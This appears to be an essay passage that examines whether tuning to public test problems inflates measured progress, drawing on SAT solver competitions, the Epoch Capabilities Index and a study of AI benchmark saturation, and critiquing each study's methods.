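One contributor submitted 393 problems, but only 14 were used in the contest. A contributor who had tuned a solver to his own problems would have known 3.5% of the test in advance. That could matter in a close race, since the winning solver, Kissat, solved 264 problems and the runner-up solved 253. However, every team had a similar advantage.

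Teams could also prepare for the 100 old problems. The organisers ran a second ranking, open to solvers that look up stored answers, so they scored it only on the 300 new problems. The same solvers led both rankings, so familiarity with the old problems hadn't decided the top places.

### Rates of improvement from 2007 to 2011

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, used the results of three earlier competitions to estimate how fast solvers were improving. She compared the best times in consecutive competitions on 189 industrial or handcrafted problems that had appeared in both and had been solved. The organisers generated other problems at random from fixed recipes, with new problems for each competition. For each of 25 recipes, she compared competitions using the time at the 25th percentile (a fairly easy problem of that type) and at the 75th (a fairly hard one).

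| Yearly reduction in solving time | 2007–2009 | 2009–2011 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated problems, industrial and handcrafted | 13% | 36% | 19% |
| New random problems, 25th percentile | 6% | 31% | 12% |
| New random problems, 75th percentile | 23% | 45% | 29% |

The summary at the front of her report gives a lower range, 5–15% a year, which doesn't match these tables.

Grace points out that the competition publishes its problems, so developers could have tuned their solvers to the ones that were repeated, but not to the random ones. She writes that progress was greater on the random problems and concludes that tuning probably didn't have a big effect. Her figures show faster progress only on the harder random problems. On the easier ones, progress was slower than on the repeated problems.

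The two rates seem to have been about the same. If tuning to known problems had produced most of the 19%, both random rates should have been far lower. A smaller effect could easily have gone unnoticed, because the rate on repeated problems nearly tripled from one period to the next. Industrial and random problems also differ, so a technique can speed up one and not the other. Developers could still tune a solver to the recipe used to generate random problems, as they can to any template.

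The choice of problems affected the measured rate much more clearly. Among the repeated problems, solvers improved by 9% a year on those that had taken under a second and by 24% a year on those that had taken over 100 seconds, so an organiser who picked harder problems would have reported faster progress by the same solvers.

Choosing problems after the fact can have an even larger effect. Grace reproduces a list that the SAT researcher João Marques-Silva compiled to illustrate how fast solvers had improved. One problem on it took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, a reduction of more than 80% a year. The period was different and the hardware is unclear, but nobody would put a problem on such a list if solvers had barely improved on it. Grace therefore trusts competitions more than retrospective surveys, and problems chosen early more than those chosen after progress had occurred.

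Her other domains give a sense of how varied the rates are:

- Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades, perhaps half of it from faster hardware.
- Go programs gained about one stone (the unit of handicap in Go) a year for three decades.
- The largest number that anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades.
- Some programs for mixed integer programming, a kind of optimisation, roughly doubled in speed every year. Grace warns that this field drew attention because of its fast progress.
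- In machine learning, gains in percentage accuracy shrank steeply over the decades, with some faster recent progress in vision.

Overall, better algorithms contributed 50–100% as much as better hardware. Grace expects even these figures to overstate the progress people care about, since things that are easy to measure tend to improve faster than things that aren't, especially when researchers use the measure as a guide. Hiding the test wouldn't change that, because a secret set of logic problems would still measure how fast a solver is and not, for example, how easy it is to maintain.

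### Twenty years of winners on one machine

Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) made a much cleaner comparison in *The SAT Museum*, which was possible because old solvers still run if someone repairs their code. They wanted to test a claim by some prominent fellow researchers that solvers had seen no major breakthrough in nearly two decades. They collected 24 solvers, made up of competition winners from 2002 to 2022 and a few historically important solvers, the oldest from 1992. They ran them all on the same hardware, with the same time limit, on the problems from six competitions: 2002, 2011, 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2022.

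On all six sets, newer solvers generally solved more problems, but Biere and colleagues warn that developers train on problems from earlier competitions. The 2022 winner was built on the 2021 winner, and its developers could use the 2021 problems to improve it. The developers of the 2021 winner had to submit it before those problems were public, and neither team had seen the 2022 set.

The paper's charts list the solvers apparently in order of how many problems they solved. The leaders on each set were:

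| Problem set | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 2019 winner | 2022 winner | 2021 winner |
| 2011 | 2022 winner | 2021 winner | 2020 winner |
| 2019 | 2020 winner | 2022 winner | 2021 winner |
| 2020 | 2022 winner | 2021 winner | 2020 winner |
| 2021 | 2022 winner | 2021 winner | 2020 winner |
| 2022 | 2021 winner | 2022 winner | 2020 winner |

The 2022 winner beat its predecessor on every problem set its developers could have known, but lost to it on the only set that was new to them. The 2020 winner did best on the 2019 problems, the newest its developers could have trained on, and fell behind its successors on later sets. Tuning to the latest public problems would produce both results. However, the paper gives only curves, not counts, so the leads may amount to a handful of problems.

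Tuning can't explain the progress over a longer period. The 2022 problems were new to all 24 solvers, and on that set the twelve winners from 2011 to 2022 rank from newest to oldest, except that the top two are swapped. So the measured gain from one year to the next may be partly or wholly tuning, while the gain over a decade is mostly real. This makes sense if each team tunes to the most recent problems, because the benefit of tuning then stays about the same size each time, while real improvements accumulate.

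It is still unclear how much faster progress looks on known problems than on new ones. Biere and colleagues have published the raw results, so somebody could measure this by counting the problems each winner solved on each set and comparing the yearly gains.

The selection of problems could also favour newer solvers. In 2020 the organisers removed every new problem that MiniSat could solve in ten minutes, which put MiniSat, and probably solvers like it, at a disadvantage on the rest. Laurent Simon, one of the competition's founders, had raised a similar concern about recent sets and suggested the 2011 problems as a check. Biere and colleagues found the same progress on those problems. They acknowledge that they all had a stake in the result, as participants or organisers of the competition.

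The timing of sudden advances is harder to establish than the long-term trend. Biere and colleagues see one jump around 2006, when solvers began to simplify a problem before searching for an answer. The date of a second jump depends on the test set. It appears in 2019 on the two newest sets and in 2016 on the older ones.

Progress in the competition also carried over unevenly to other uses of solvers. Biere and colleagues cite Dutertre, who ran solvers from 2019 on problems from software and hardware analysis. These solvers beat MiniSat, but the competition's runner-up finished seventh. In another study they cite, Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva used competition winners from 2016 to 2020 as components of larger optimisation programs and found an improvement over MiniSat on only two families of problems. A third study, on another task, found a large improvement. New competition problems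 protect against tuning to particular formulas, but developers can still tailor solvers to the way the competition uses them.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

AI researchers can't simply rerun every model on every test. Older models fail all the items of a new benchmark, newer models solve nearly all the items of an old one, and the range in which a benchmark separates models may last only months. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by linking benchmarks through the models they have in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the method. It predicts the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

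$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. A program searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once, without using dates. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

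The scale has no natural zero or unit. The predictions would stay the same if every capability and difficulty rose by 5, or if every capability and difficulty doubled and every slope halved. The researchers therefore anchored the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 from March 2023 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. The public index uses the same method with different units.

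On this scale the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. When the researchers repeatedly dropped some benchmarks at random, the estimate mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64. The choice of benchmarks alone can therefore change the measured speed by about a fifth in either direction.

### Testing the index for gaming

The test for gaming compares nine benchmarks on which large developers had publicized their results (the "optimized-for" group) with ten others. The researchers had to fit capabilities separately for each group.

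Fitting the advertised and unadvertised benchmarks separately produces two unrelated scales, and only an anchor, a benchmark included in both groups, can connect them. No benchmark is both advertised and unadvertised, so the researchers used each of the 19 benchmarks in turn as the anchor, which put it in the wrong group for one of the two fits. They then averaged the results over all the anchors.

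The paper describes the resulting difference of 0.12 units as a sixth of a year's progress, but at the paper's rate of 0.55 units a year, it is about 2.6 months of progress, which is closer to a fifth of a year.

To test whether chance could explain the difference, the researchers kept each anchor in both groups and randomly split the other benchmarks in half, 100 times per anchor. The random groups differed by at least as much as the real ones in 22% of splits on average, ranging from 10% to 37% depending on the anchor.

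This result doesn't rule out a good deal of gaming. By a rough calculation from that 22%, the data would also fit a true difference of 0.3 or 0.4 units, which is seven to nine months of progress. The effect on the measured speed depends on when the inflation arose. If it grew from zero to 0.12 units over the nearly two and a half years between GPT-4 and GPT-5, it would account for 0.05 of the 0.55 units a year, or less than a tenth. If it grew to 0.4 units, it would account for almost a third.

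The researchers compared only the levels of the two groups of benchmarks. Estimating a yearly rate for each group and comparing those would have tested the speed directly. The labels are also crude. For example, the hidden part of FrontierMath counts as optimized-for because developers report scores on it. To keep the two groups similar in difficulty, the researchers left out benchmarks from before 2024. This excluded GSM8K and MMLU, for which other studies had found signs of tuning.

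A less obvious limitation is in the formula itself. Suppose tuning raises every model's result on a benchmark by the same amount $\delta$, measured before $\sigma$ turns it into a percentage. Then

$$\alpha_b(C_m - D_b) + \delta = \alpha_b\big(C_m - D'_b\big), \qquad D'_b = D_b - \frac{\delta}{\alpha_b}$$

The fit lowers the benchmark's difficulty and leaves the capabilities unchanged. If the gain grew in proportion to capability, the fit would similarly steepen the benchmark's slope. The test can therefore detect only tuning that a change in difficulty or slope doesn't account for, such as a sudden gain for the newest models.

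This partly protects the index, because inflation that all models share doesn't make any of them look more capable than the others. But it also means that a small difference in the gaming test is weaker evidence of uninflated scores than it seems.

The index agrees fairly well with METR's time horizons. It accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while the typical single benchmark accounts for 62%. SWE-bench Verified did not help predict horizons. Averaging over many benchmarks probably cancels some of the tuning to each one. But two measures that both rise steadily over time will agree closely even if one rises too fast, so this agreement can't establish how fast AI is progressing.

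Google DeepMind, whose models are on the index, paid for the study, and two of its researchers took part.

### Do hidden tests last longer?

If tuning made public scores rise much faster, public benchmarks should saturate sooner than hidden ones. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in 60 text benchmarks, most of them taken from developers' own reports, and found none. They conclude that hiding the test data doesn't prevent saturation.

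They treat a benchmark as saturated when its best models can no longer be told apart. For each one they took the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best $s_5$, divided the difference by its standard error, and turned the result into an index between 0 and 1:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_\Delta}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high saturation, defined as an index of 0.7 or more. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance.

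Their standard error is unusual because it uses the square root of the number of items in place of the number itself. They did this to keep the largest benchmarks from dominating, since the number of items varied from a few dozen to several hundred thousand. The 500 problems of MATH-500 are thus treated as if there were about 22. The five best models on it scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives $R = 0.30$ and a very high index of 0.92. With the ordinary standard error, $R$ would be 1.4 and the index 0.14, which they class as low.

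When Akhtar and colleagues tried the ordinary version on all 60 benchmarks, the order stayed nearly the same, but only 18% of the benchmarks remained in the same category. The claim that about half of all benchmarks are saturated therefore depends heavily on which version is used.

The index also measures only how close the leading scores are to each other. LiveBench has an index of 0.99, although its best models score about 79%. Its top five scores could be close because several developers happened to release similar models. And an index from a single date can't show how long a benchmark took to saturate, so it can't show which benchmarks saturated faster.

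The comparison of public and hidden tests has a more basic problem, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Of the 56 public ones, 29 were saturated. Even if none of the four private ones had been, chance would produce such a result about 6 times in 100. No result from the four could have made the difference in shares significant by the usual threshold. Akhtar and colleagues also compared the index values and adjusted for age and other properties, but four private benchmarks are too few to support the claim that secrecy makes no difference.

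Even the count of four private benchmarks is uncertain. In another copy of the paper, on co-author Shubham Singh's website, Akhtar and colleagues count 52 public and 8 private benchmarks among the same 60. With eight private benchmarks, the comparison could at least have detected a very large effect, for example if at most one had been saturated. ARC-AGI and FrontierMath were also each only partly hidden, so a single label of public or private fits them badly. There are smaller errors too, such as an entry that lists 564 questions for GPQA Diamond, which has 198.

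Even if a larger study confirmed the result, it wouldn't contradict the evidence that public scores are inflated. Hidden tests also saturate when models really improve, as they did on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles and FrontierMath's withheld problems. Practice on similar tasks raises hidden scores too. Akhtar and colleagues suggest this when they write that secrecy doesn't help once developers know what kind of questions to expect.

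A large inflation in scores can also amount to only a few months of progress. Suppose the best scores on a test rise by 20 points a year, and exposure to the public items adds a constant 8 points, as much as the worst-affected models lost on the rewritten school arithmetic problems. The public version then reaches any given score about five months before a hidden version would. Five months matters a lot when comparing developers, as the lag of open-weight models showed. But nobody would notice it in a sample of benchmarks that range in age from one month to nine and a half years and include four or eight hidden ones.
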